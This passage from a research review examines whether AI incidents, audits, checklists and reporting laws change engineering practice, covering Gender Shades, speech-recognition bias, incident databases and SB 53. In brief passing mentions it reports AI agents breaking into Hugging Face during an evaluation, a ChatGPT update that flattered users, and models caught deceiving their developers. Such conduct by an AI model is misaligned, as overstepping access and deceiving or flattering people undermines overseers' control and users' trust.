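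Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort the risks that developers did mention, along with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, into the same categories. The largest categories were as follows.

| Kind of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
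| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The gap is most striking for malicious use. One developer of a video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which is too vague to guide much testing. The incident database includes a case in which scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. A team could use that case to test whether its model will produce such a video.

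However, the two columns describe different populations. Most of the models on Hugging Face process language, whereas the database also covers cars and robots and depends on what the press reports. Developers often copy risk sections from one card to another, and the percentages include every copy. Someone who publishes a small model may have no control over what scammers do with it. The comparison suggests where incident records could add to model cards, but nobody in this study read an incident record and then revised a card.

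### Matching incidents to products already in use

Participants in the Farsight study complained that the incidents were irrelevant, and a newer method might help. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) argues that searching by model or vendor name works badly, because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated products and the most relevant incident may involve a different model. For example, a company that uses a language model to screen job applicants can learn more from a failure in another hiring tool than from one in a recipe app built on the same model.

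The method therefore compares intended uses. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of the system's purpose, as it might have been written before anything went wrong. It writes a similar statement for each entry in a company's list of AI systems, and the software compares the embeddings of the two statements. An incident in which a coding assistant produced unlicensed code could match a company that uses a different coding assistant. Because the company can repeat the search as new incidents arrive, it can also receive warnings after release, when Farsight's user has stopped writing prompts.

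Trustible, which sells AI governance software, developed the method. The company sponsors the AI Incident Database and employs Kornilova, although the database says that Trustible did not pay for the post. Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may misdescribe a system's purpose, and that finding no match does not mean a product is safe. They do not report how often the matches are relevant or whether any company changed a product because of one. The method is a plausible answer to Farsight's relevance problem, but it still needs a trial.

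### What makes a checklist item usable

*Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) reports experiments in which 1,043 people compared descriptions of products that followed or violated one of 18 design guidelines. In the 16 experiments that worked as planned, people generally found the products that followed the guideline more useful. The experiments did not test whether development teams would follow the guidelines.

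In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They drafted a fairness checklist and revised it over two rounds of workshops, in which participants marked the items that would be easy or difficult for their teams.

Participants wanted the checklist items to fit the way they already worked, so the researchers arranged them by stage of development, from first idea to monitoring after launch. Many earlier checklists had one heading per principle. The researchers also identified moments at each stage when teams already paused. Participants asked for worked examples too, and one said that a privacy template with one or two rows filled in had made the rest much easier to complete. Participants found it hardest to consult the people a product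 affects and to monitor fairness after release, when teams typically tracked revenue and speed but had no process for tracking fairness.

Even a well-placed checklist item has to be translated into a task. For a follow-up paper, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations, three of whom had used the checklist. One participant loved a question about whom a system would give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it. For a speech recogniser, "monitor fairness criteria" might become a weekly comparison of error rates across accents, with a named engineer to run it and a manager to read the results. Participants generally expected product managers to translate items this way, but on many teams nobody was clearly responsible for it.

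Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a collection of advice on designing AI products, seems to have helped practitioners with more than design problems. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 practitioners, who said they also used the guidebook to educate themselves, communicate with colleagues in other roles and write internal guidance. They wanted more help at the start, when a team decides what to build. As with the checklist follow-up, these are people's own accounts of how they worked.

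### When a checklist becomes box-ticking

A checklist item becomes box-ticking when a team can complete it without learning anything, or when a bad answer has no consequences. Several participants in the 2020 study feared this. One recalled colleagues who had ticked off a security checklist and wrongly assumed their product was secure. Another thought any item with a numerical target would be easy to game.

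Madaio and colleagues responded by leaving out specific fairness thresholds and using words such as "scrutinize" to prompt discussion. This makes the checklist harder to game, but also makes it harder to tell whether a team has done the work. Practitioners consulted for *RAI Guidelines* (2023), which turned 22 guidelines into an interactive tool, likewise found it difficult to judge how well their own systems matched the guidelines. A release gate needs a pass-or-fail result. Teams could set their own thresholds, as Madaio and colleagues invite them to, but the thresholds would constrain them only if they set them before seeing the results.

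Someone also needs the authority to stop a release. In the follow-up, participants did not know who could decide whether an item was complete or stop a product from going ahead. One wanted a trained adviser to review the answers, while another worried that a compliance officer would turn the exercise into "busywork". Accessibility offers an encouraging precedent. A participant in the 2020 study said teams had once shipped products despite accessibility problems, but now held such products back.

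Checklists have not made fairness work routine across the industry. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners, found that fairness checks were still inconsistent and often improvised. The recommender-system builders interviewed for *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) all spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, and their managers did not treat it as an emergency. A public incident can make fairness urgent, at least for the company it happens to.

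### No trial reached a release

Only the Google study compares the two kinds of tool directly, and it measures only awareness of harms. Farsight helped people list more harms than the guideline document did, but this may be due more to its language model than to the incidents it shows.

The evidence on both sides about decisions and changed practice is anecdotal, but checklists have slightly more of it because some teams had used them on real projects. One data science manager in the follow-up described going through a checklist called Deon at the start of each project. When someone later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could refer to that discussion and explain that it needed the data to measure whether the model affected groups differently. There is no comparable account in these studies from a working team that used Farsight or the incident database.

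Teams could also combine the two approaches. Practitioners wanted examples in their checklists, and a matched incident could serve as one. A checklist could set a time for people to raise relevant incidents they find and require a colleague to respond.

None of these studies followed a product to release. The Farsight sessions lasted at most 90 minutes, and Feffer and colleagues collected their last questionnaires within three days of the class. Madaio and colleagues planned to pilot their checklist with teams in 2020, but their 2024 study still relied on what practitioners remembered or imagined. In that study, Madaio and colleagues called for researchers to observe teams at work over time.

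## What happened to products after public audits named their failures

The trials of tools ended before release, but audits can measure whether a product on sale improved. In a public audit, outsiders test a product, publish the results and name the company behind it. If they later repeat the test and add companies they had not named before, the result is close to a natural experiment. An audit finding is closer to an incident than to a principle because it concerns a particular product's failure. But it describes a pattern of errors, and uneven error rates count as a failure only under a principle of fairness.

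### The Gender Shades audit

In the spring of 2017, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold the programs to developers for use in other products. In two existing collections of test photographs, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

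The programs misclassified between 6% and 12% of people overall, but the errors were very unevenly spread.

| Company, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Poor photographs could have caused some of this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the parliament included many people of each skin type. In the South African portraits, Microsoft's program misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

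The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times named the companies about seven weeks later.

### The same test fifteen months later

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits. By then all three companies had released new versions. The re-audit added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company. The 2017 overall rates below come from the re-audit and are up to 0.1 points lower than the original ones.

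| Company | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in 2018) | 20.8% → 1.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 6.2% → 0.5% |
| Face++ (named in 2018) | 34.5% → 4.1% | 0.8% → 0.5% | 9.9% → 1.6% |
| IBM (named in 2018) | 34.7% → 17.0% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 12.1% → 4.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested → 22.5% | not tested → 0.0% | not tested → 6.6% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested → 31.4% | not tested → 0.0% | not tested → 8.7% |

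The number of darker-skinned women misclassified by Microsoft's product fell from about 56 of 271 to about four. Microsoft thus reached the highest of the five levels of change, fewer repeated failures, although only on one set of photographs. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at every company.

### Comparing the named and unnamed companies

Among the three companies that the first audit named, the average error rate for darker-skinned women fell 22.5 percentage points, from 30.0% to 7.5%. Estimating the audit's effect would require subtracting the improvement that unnamed companies made over the same period. That improvement is unknown because nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, but their 2018 results limit what it could be.

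Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9% error in August 2018. To match the named companies' 22.5-point improvement, they would have had to start at 49.4%, about the error rate of a coin flip. If they started at 35%, close to where Face++ and IBM started, they improved by about 8 points, about 14 points less than the named companies.

The extra improvement is an effect of the audit only if the named companies would otherwise have improved as much as the unnamed ones, and five companies are too few to establish this. If the audit had made no difference and the companies' ranking were random, Amazon and Kairos would have taken the last two places one time in ten. IBM's result was closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the re-audit does not prove that the first audit caused the companies to respond.

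There is also evidence that the audits prompted companies to change their products. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and Microsoft described changes to its training data and testing. Amazon released a new version after a re-audit named it in 2019. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's differences between groups were smaller in gender classification, the task the audits had examined, than in the other tasks tested. I would be surprised if all of this were a coincidence.

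The effect of publicity is harder to separate from that of private notice, because the named companies got both. IBM released its new version 66 days after the researchers wrote to it, in time for them to present the new results with their paper. It had probably started work before the headlines appeared, although it knew they were coming. IBM published its principles for trust and transparency three months after the new version, so the published document is unlikely to have prompted the fix.

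### Other explanations for the improvement

Face recognition was improving quickly anyway. Biometric Update reported that in tests by the standards agency NIST, the best error rate for matching faces fell from 4% to 0.2% in five years because of a newer type of neural network. General progress would also narrow the gap between groups, because the programs already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men and had more room to improve on everyone else. But Amazon had access to the same techniques, and its program still misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women. General progress therefore better explains why companies could fix the problem than which companies did.

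Another possibility is that the companies improved their results on the audit's portraits without improving their products more generally. Raji and Buolamwini say that nobody had shared the portraits with any company before the re-audit. However, *Gender Shades* offered them for download and described them in enough detail for a company to collect similar ones from parliamentary websites. IBM built a replica of the set and reported an error rate of 3.5% on it for darker-skinned women, while the re-audit found 17%. The main reason for the difference seems to be that IBM counted only the answers its program was at least 99% confident in. The Mercury News (2018) reported IBM's claim that it had cut its error rate nearly tenfold, but by the auditors' method the rate had only halved.

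*Saving Face* used photographs of celebrities instead of members of parliament. Companies that earlier audits had named still had smaller differences between groups than companies they had not named, which provides some reassurance that the improvement was not confined to the original portraits.

The auditors picked Microsoft and IBM for their market share and investment in AI, and Face++ partly to see whether a Chinese program would do better on different faces. They later added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had written publicly about the first audit, *Gender Shades*. The choice was not random, and large companies with a reputation to protect may respond faster whether or not anyone names them. Size alone is not a good explanation, though, since Amazon is comparable to IBM and Microsoft. Picking the named companies for their bad results would have made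 some improvement likely by chance, but the auditors did not do that. Kairos already knew about the problem, and if it had made improvements in response to *Gender Shades*, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

IBM's fix caused a new problem. To make its training data more varied, the company built a large collection of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

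### A speech study that reached Microsoft's rules

The face audits show a result but little about how the companies changed their work. For speech recognition, there is more evidence of changes in how companies work than of the results.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's program was the most accurate for both groups, with rates of 27% and 15%.

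The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so regional accents may account for some of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues ruled out word choice as the cause by comparing 206 short phrases that speakers from both groups had used, such as "and my mother was a". The error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high. They concluded that the programs handled pronunciation and rhythm poorly, probably because their makers had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers.

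Microsoft (2022) cited the study when it published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building AI systems. It admitted that its tests before release had not properly covered the variety in how people speak. After the study appeared, the company hired a sociolinguist and tried to collect recordings from a wider range of speakers. Microsoft says the Standard records this approach so that other teams can find such gaps earlier.

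This is a fairly clear case of a failure leading to a rule. Microsoft introduced the first version of the Standard internally in autumn 2019, about when Koenecke and colleagues submitted their paper, so that version had little chance to prevent the problem. But Microsoft credits the outside study, rather than its own rules, with revealing the gap in its testing.

Microsoft's impact assessment template has a goal called "quality of service", which applies to any system, not only speech systems, that might work less well for some demographic groups. The team has to identify those groups, decide which to prioritise and explain how the concern applies. Microsoft requires an assessment early in the development of every AI system, followed by a review.

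The effect on release decisions is less clear. Microsoft says in *Use cases for Speech to text* that it tests each version of its speech model to make sure there is no large gap between groups. It does not say how large a gap would stop a release, and as of October 2024 it was still promising more detailed fairness results "soon". It does give a threshold for overall accuracy, requiring a new model to reduce the word error rate by at least 5% relative to the current one.

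A model could pass that test while the racial gap grew. Suppose 10% of the test recordings are of Black speakers and the rest are of white speakers, with the error rates Koenecke and colleagues found, 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Cutting the rate for white speakers to 14.1% would reduce the overall rate by 5%, even if nothing improved for Black speakers. The gap would widen from 12 percentage points to 12.9. Microsoft's separate fairness tests are supposed to catch this, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

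### Whether the gains lasted and spread

Nobody can now repeat the original face audit in full, because IBM left the face recognition market in 2020 and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it was retiring the feature that inferred gender from faces. The best later evidence concerns Amazon. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) found Amazon's program consistently accurate across genders and across faces people would rate as attractive or unattractive. Two freely available programs, InsightFace and DeepFace, did less well, and DeepFace made far more errors on women in the unattractive group. Amazon's improvement therefore seems to have lasted, but it did not spread to every tool a developer might use instead.

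The improvement did not spread reliably to other tasks either. As Raji and Buolamwini later noted, NIST tested 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. The programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the program. Such a mistake can lead police to the wrong suspect, which is more serious than getting someone's gender wrong in an advertisement. *Saving Face* suggests that audits may give companies a reason to improve their products only on the tasks that auditors test.

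An audit's findings also depend on which groups the auditors include. The parliamentary portraits had only two gender labels. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which commercial services, including those of Microsoft and IBM, were consistently worse at classifying transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. New products need their own audits. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examines gender and skin-tone bias in image generators from Google and OpenAI that did not exist at the time of the first audits.

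No one has repeated the 2020 speech recognition test on the same companies and recordings. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a 2022 test of four of the five companies. The table compares its word error rates with those for the identical phrases in the earlier study.

| Company | Koenecke and colleagues: Black / white speakers | Scott and colleagues: Black / white speakers |
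|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% / 12% | 24% / 14% |
| Google | 17% / 11% | 26% / 16% |
| Amazon | 18% / 8% | 9% / 7% |
| IBM | 21% / 10% | 21% / 21% |
| Microsoft | 13% / 7% | not tested |

At three of the four companies, the ratio between the groups was smaller in 2022. This is weak evidence of progress, because Scott and colleagues had only four speakers per group, who read words from a list. Measuring only the gap that made the news would also have missed a problem at IBM, whose program performed equally for Black and white speakers but had an error rate of 35% for ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers. The test did not include Microsoft, the company that changed its rules, so it can't show whether Microsoft did better than the others.

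A related Microsoft product had a similar problem a year after the speech study. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* tested software that identifies people by their voices, including a Microsoft service from March 2021, more than a year before the second version of the Standard came out. Average accuracy was 78% for white speakers, 66% for Black speakers and 61% for Asian speakers.

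More recent results are discouraging for speech recognition as a whole. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites an evaluation of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, which found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. In Mojarad and Tang's own tests on 223 African American speakers, larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but were not consistently better at handling two features of African American English, including leaving out "is", as in "she happy". They recommend training on those features specifically and measuring errors on them separately, since the average can improve while the errors on those features persist.

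## What incident databases record about responses to failures

An audit can show improvement when someone runs the same test twice, but few products are tested this way. Incident databases cover thousands of failures in products of every kind, and many entries mention what happened next. However, it is hard to tell from them how often a failure changes engineering practice, because they consist mostly of news reports, and journalists write far more about lawsuits and apologies than about test suites.

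### Who compiles the databases, and for whom

Three databases collect AI incidents of all kinds: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined entries from all three, and the last column of the table shows how many came from each.

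| Database | How entries get in | What counts | Main purpose | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story; editors review it and group reports of the same event | Harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Helping product managers, risk officers and engineers avoid past mistakes | 1,200 |
| AIAAIC Repository | The project gathers public reports and accepts submissions | Public events that cause or could cause harm | Exposing harm and misuse, with a focus on transparency and accountability | 1,478 |
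| OECD monitor | The OECD gathers articles from news media worldwide in near real time | Events that led to harm, and hazards that could | Helping policymakers, practitioners and others understand emerging risks | 7,027 |

The same event can appear in more than one database, so the 9,705 entries probably describe fewer incidents than that.

The AI Incident Database, the only one of the three aimed mainly at people inside companies, depends heavily on a few contributors. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most people submit a single report while a handful have submitted hundreds, and that the most prolific are current or former editors. One of them said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. The number of reports per incident ranges from one to 58 and depends partly on how long the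 contributor kept looking.

### Why the entries contain little engineering detail

Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared what the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and a smaller catalogue called Where in the World Is AI? record about each case. All three tended to cover where an incident happened and in which industry, but captured little about its causes, its impact or the response. Turri and Dzombak distinguish a failure's observable features from its underlying factors. A news report can show that a Tesla braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up, but to prevent a repeat, an engineer would also want to know what the software had detected, which version was running and what data the company had trained it on.

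The cause may also lie well before the incident. Turri's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a talk for a NIST workshop, lists data updates, retraining and even the response to an earlier incident among the points where something can go wrong. A reporter who arrives after the incident will rarely learn about these.

Some of the missing facts are secret, but others are unknown even to the companies involved, so a law that forced companies to report everything they knew would still leave gaps. Drawing on seven years of the AI Incident Database's work, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a company may not have logged what its system did, that logs can be lost or destroyed, and that customers often adapt a model in ways its developer can't see.

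The editors have tried to fill some of the gaps with expert judgement. One of the database's classification schemes records a system's goal, its method and the technical cause of the failure, and marks each item as "known" or "potential". By 2024, they had applied it to 188 of more than 750 incidents. The labels show the uncertainty, but an engineer who builds a test around a "potential" cause may still be testing for the wrong thing.

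More detailed records allow a fuller analysis of a failure. Richards and colleagues describe Macrae's study of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 technical, organisational and cultural sources of risk, far more than most database entries would support. He could do so because regulators had investigated the crash and published their reports, which they do for few other AI incidents.

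In many other cases, the AI system did not malfunction. Voice-cloning software, for example, works as designed when scammers use it to clone someone's voice. Deepfakes were involved in 80% of the incidents in which neither the developer nor the user of the AI system was known. A developer can still learn from such incidents that a product needs safeguards.

### Five official responses

The AI Incident Database's editors hoped that companies would supply the missing detail. Since 2023, they have tagged reports that contain an official public response from whoever allegedly developed or deployed the system. A response must at least acknowledge the incident directly and without prompting. Ideally, it is a short postmortem that also explains what happened, why, and what the company is doing to prevent a repeat.

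Richards and colleagues downloaded the whole database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged responses in only 48 of the incidents. The researchers read the 163 tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition, leaving five official responses. (The paper gives the number of tagged reports as 64 in one place, but only 163 fits the 97%.) No company appeared to have submitted its own response.

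Many of the other tagged reports described the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the database recorded a campaign by parents and the reintroduction of a bill in Congress. Others quoted a company's reply to a journalist, which often blamed someone else. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running articles by invented authors, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles. The developer of a sepsis-prediction program that made far more errors in a hospital than advertised pointed out that customers could adjust it.

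The official responses included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The operator of a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy published a "Field Incident Report", and Google admitted that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images, including racially diverse Nazis. All the companies said they intended to improve, but according to Richards and colleagues, none said what it had learned or would do differently.

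This is strong evidence that engineers cannot use this database to find accounts of failures that include the fixes, but much weaker evidence about what the companies did. Google could have changed Gemini's training and tests without describing the changes to anyone. The tags also exclude any response that nobody submitted to the database, and OpenAI published its much fuller account of the ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users after the researchers downloaded the data.

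Richards and colleagues looked for conditions that make a substantial response more likely. Incidents in which one company both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. That is 16 incidents, when a 45% share would be about 22, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers also note that Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay harmed users but opened a formal inquiry within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the researchers call this evidence tentative.

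Outside pressure seems a more plausible condition for change. Where harms to users fell under existing law, regulators forced large companies to respond. One of the few entries that describe a change in practice concerns the Detroit police, who added safeguards to their use of face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. However, the entry does not show that the software's developer changed anything.

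### What news reports say was done

Popchanovska and colleagues looked more broadly at what the press reported anyone doing after an incident. They took one article per entry and had a language model list every action that followed the incident. The model found at least one action in 6,902 of the 9,705 entries. A formatting error removed nine of these, and the model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a set of 32 kinds of response.

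The lowest and highest shares among the three databases were as follows.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restricting or withdrawing a system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support for people | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3.3–4.4% |

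Richards and colleagues found tagged responses in 5% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, whereas Popchanovska and colleagues found some response in 95% of its entries. The figures differ mainly because Popchanovska and colleagues also count victims' lawsuits, police inquiries and remarks to reporters as responses.

Engineering changes are less visible. Popchanovska and colleagues' totals imply that internal governance and technical controls together make up about 15% of all labels in each database, so technical controls, which include model alignment, security and content filters, make up less than 15%. Testing and auditing, a separate label, was not among the most common, so it applies to at most 31% of classified entries in the AI Incident Database, 24% in the OECD monitor and 21% in AIAAIC, and probably fewer.

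Lawsuits are public and attract news coverage, while a company that retrains a model or adds a test may tell nobody. Popchanovska and colleagues say their data probably under-represent internal fixes for this reason. Denial is probably under-represented too, since a company that ignores a complaint seldom makes the news. The data therefore don't show that companies prefer legal responses to technical fixes.

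The investigation figure may also count different kinds of investigation together, such as a police investigation of a scammer and a company's search for the cause of a fault, because the language model was given only the names of the 32 labels, without definitions. Two people who labelled 300 entries under the same conditions agreed with the model's labels at least as well as with each other's. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but they may not match the researchers' definitions.

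Above all, the study records the responses people announced, not whether they carried them out or whether the responses worked. It found nine responses in a Daily Mail article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and a new system for spotting harmful content. According to the headline, the app was "STILL" showing such videos. The news site CNET eventually issued corrections to more than half of its AI-written articles. It told staff in January that it would stop using AI to write them, but in February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

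Two features of the method make this problem worse. First, in a check of 375 extracted statements, 87% were faithful to the article, but most of the others had lost its hedging or attribution, which can make a promise read as a fact. Second, the researchers used only the first article that the database linked to for each entry. Articles written in the first days after a failure can report a promise to investigate, but they hardly ever report tests that engineers add months later.

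The clearest example Popchanovska and colleagues describe of a failure leading to change comes from Italy in 2023. After a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, fixed several of the violations the authority had identified, and then restored the service, maintaining throughout that it complied with EU privacy law. The breach prompted the order, but the authority needed an existing rule to enforce, so the case supports the view that incidents and binding rules work together to change practice.

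### What a repeated failure can show

If companies learned from incidents, the same failure should become rarer. Researchers could try to check this by counting similar entries over time, but the number of entries depends on four things:

entries = uses of the system × failures per use × share of failures that reach the press × share of those that someone adds to the database

How often a system fails depends directly on how well engineers fixed the problem, but how many of its failures enter a database also depends on press coverage. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year. If journalists cover 20 failures in the first year and contributors add them all, the database gains 20 entries. If journalists cover only five the next year, the number of new entries drops by 75% even though the system fails as often as before. This could plausibly happen because, as Richards and colleagues note, the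 press favours incidents that are surprising or controversial, and a repeat is by definition less surprising.

The database's selection of incidents can be misleading. Seven entries concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that the focus on police systems partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors. Almost all the reports in the database are also in English.

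Editors must also decide what counts as a repeat. The AI Incident Database defines a "variant" as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an earlier one, but the causes are usually unknown. Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, and Paeth and colleagues give examples with quite different faults, such as unexpected braking on a highway and mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. Some entries also combine many events, including one that covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), lists whether to count recurrences as one incident or many as an unsettled question.

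Repeated entries can show that a problem has not been solved. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, journalists reported that it was the third such crash into an emergency vehicle. If the crashes had the same cause, any fix Tesla made after the first one was incomplete. The entries don't show whether Tesla had tried to fix the problem, or whether such crashes were becoming more or less common per mile.

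A failure can recur even after a well-publicised punishment, as happened with invented citations in court filings. In New York, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer in Utah later did the same, and two firms in a California case had to pay $31,000 after relying on other AI tools. None of the five entries that Popchanovska and colleagues examined reported a restriction on the AI tools. Courts punished the users, which gave the tools' developers little direct reason to change anything.

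A better study would start with specific fixes that companies have announced and search for later failures of the same system with the same cause. Popchanovska and colleagues propose linking responses to recurrence in this way as future work. To estimate whether a fix reduced failures, and not only whether it eliminated them, researchers would also need to know the date of each software version and how much the system was used.

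### Reporting duties in Europe and California

Governments can demand information that journalists cannot get. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe the European Commission's reporting templates, where companies enter the product's software version, what went wrong and the likely cause. An engineer would learn more from a completed form than from most newspaper articles, although companies can leave the definitive cause to a final report.

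Few such reports are likely soon, however, because the EU adopted a law in June 2026 that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI embedded in other products from 2 August 2028. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment and education, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the law also strengthens central supervision. The EU's AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports. This could help the office notice the same failure in several countries.

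California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, runs a portal for confidential reports from companies and the public, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

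Under SB 53's narrow definition, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. Critics cited by CalMatters (2025) object that the law's definition of catastrophic risk omits disinformation and discrimination. Both are common in the public databases, so SB 53 will do little to improve the record of everyday failures.

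Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

California's reports need not contain much that an engineer could learn from. The law, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It does not require a cause or a fix. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law gives other developers no access.

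From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information for the legislature and the governor. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Few companies build models of this kind, so removing the details that identify them will probably also remove much of what other engineers could use. For example, a summary might include the fact that two developers had caught models deceiving them, but not how either found out.

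Turri and Dzombak credit confidentiality with encouraging participation in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which holds over a million reports. But that system also lets others learn from the reports. Turri's talk proposes a similar combination for AI, with mandatory reports that a federal body can investigate and a separate channel where engineers can describe failures anonymously.

California may extend its rules. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and in November the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. For now, engineers at other companies who want to learn from a reported incident must rely on the news or what the developer chooses to publish.

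## How software teams turn a failure into work, and how often the lesson is kept

Engineers who investigate their own company's failure can use logs, version history and colleagues' memories, which are rarely available to journalists. Large software companies use a well-documented procedure, the postmortem, to turn this information into fixes. There is much less evidence on how often teams finish the fixes or avoid repeating the failure.

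### How a postmortem works

The most detailed public guidance comes from Google. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's 2016 book on keeping services running, advises teams to decide in advance which events need a postmortem. Typical triggers include data loss, a disruption that users notice, and a fault that monitoring missed.

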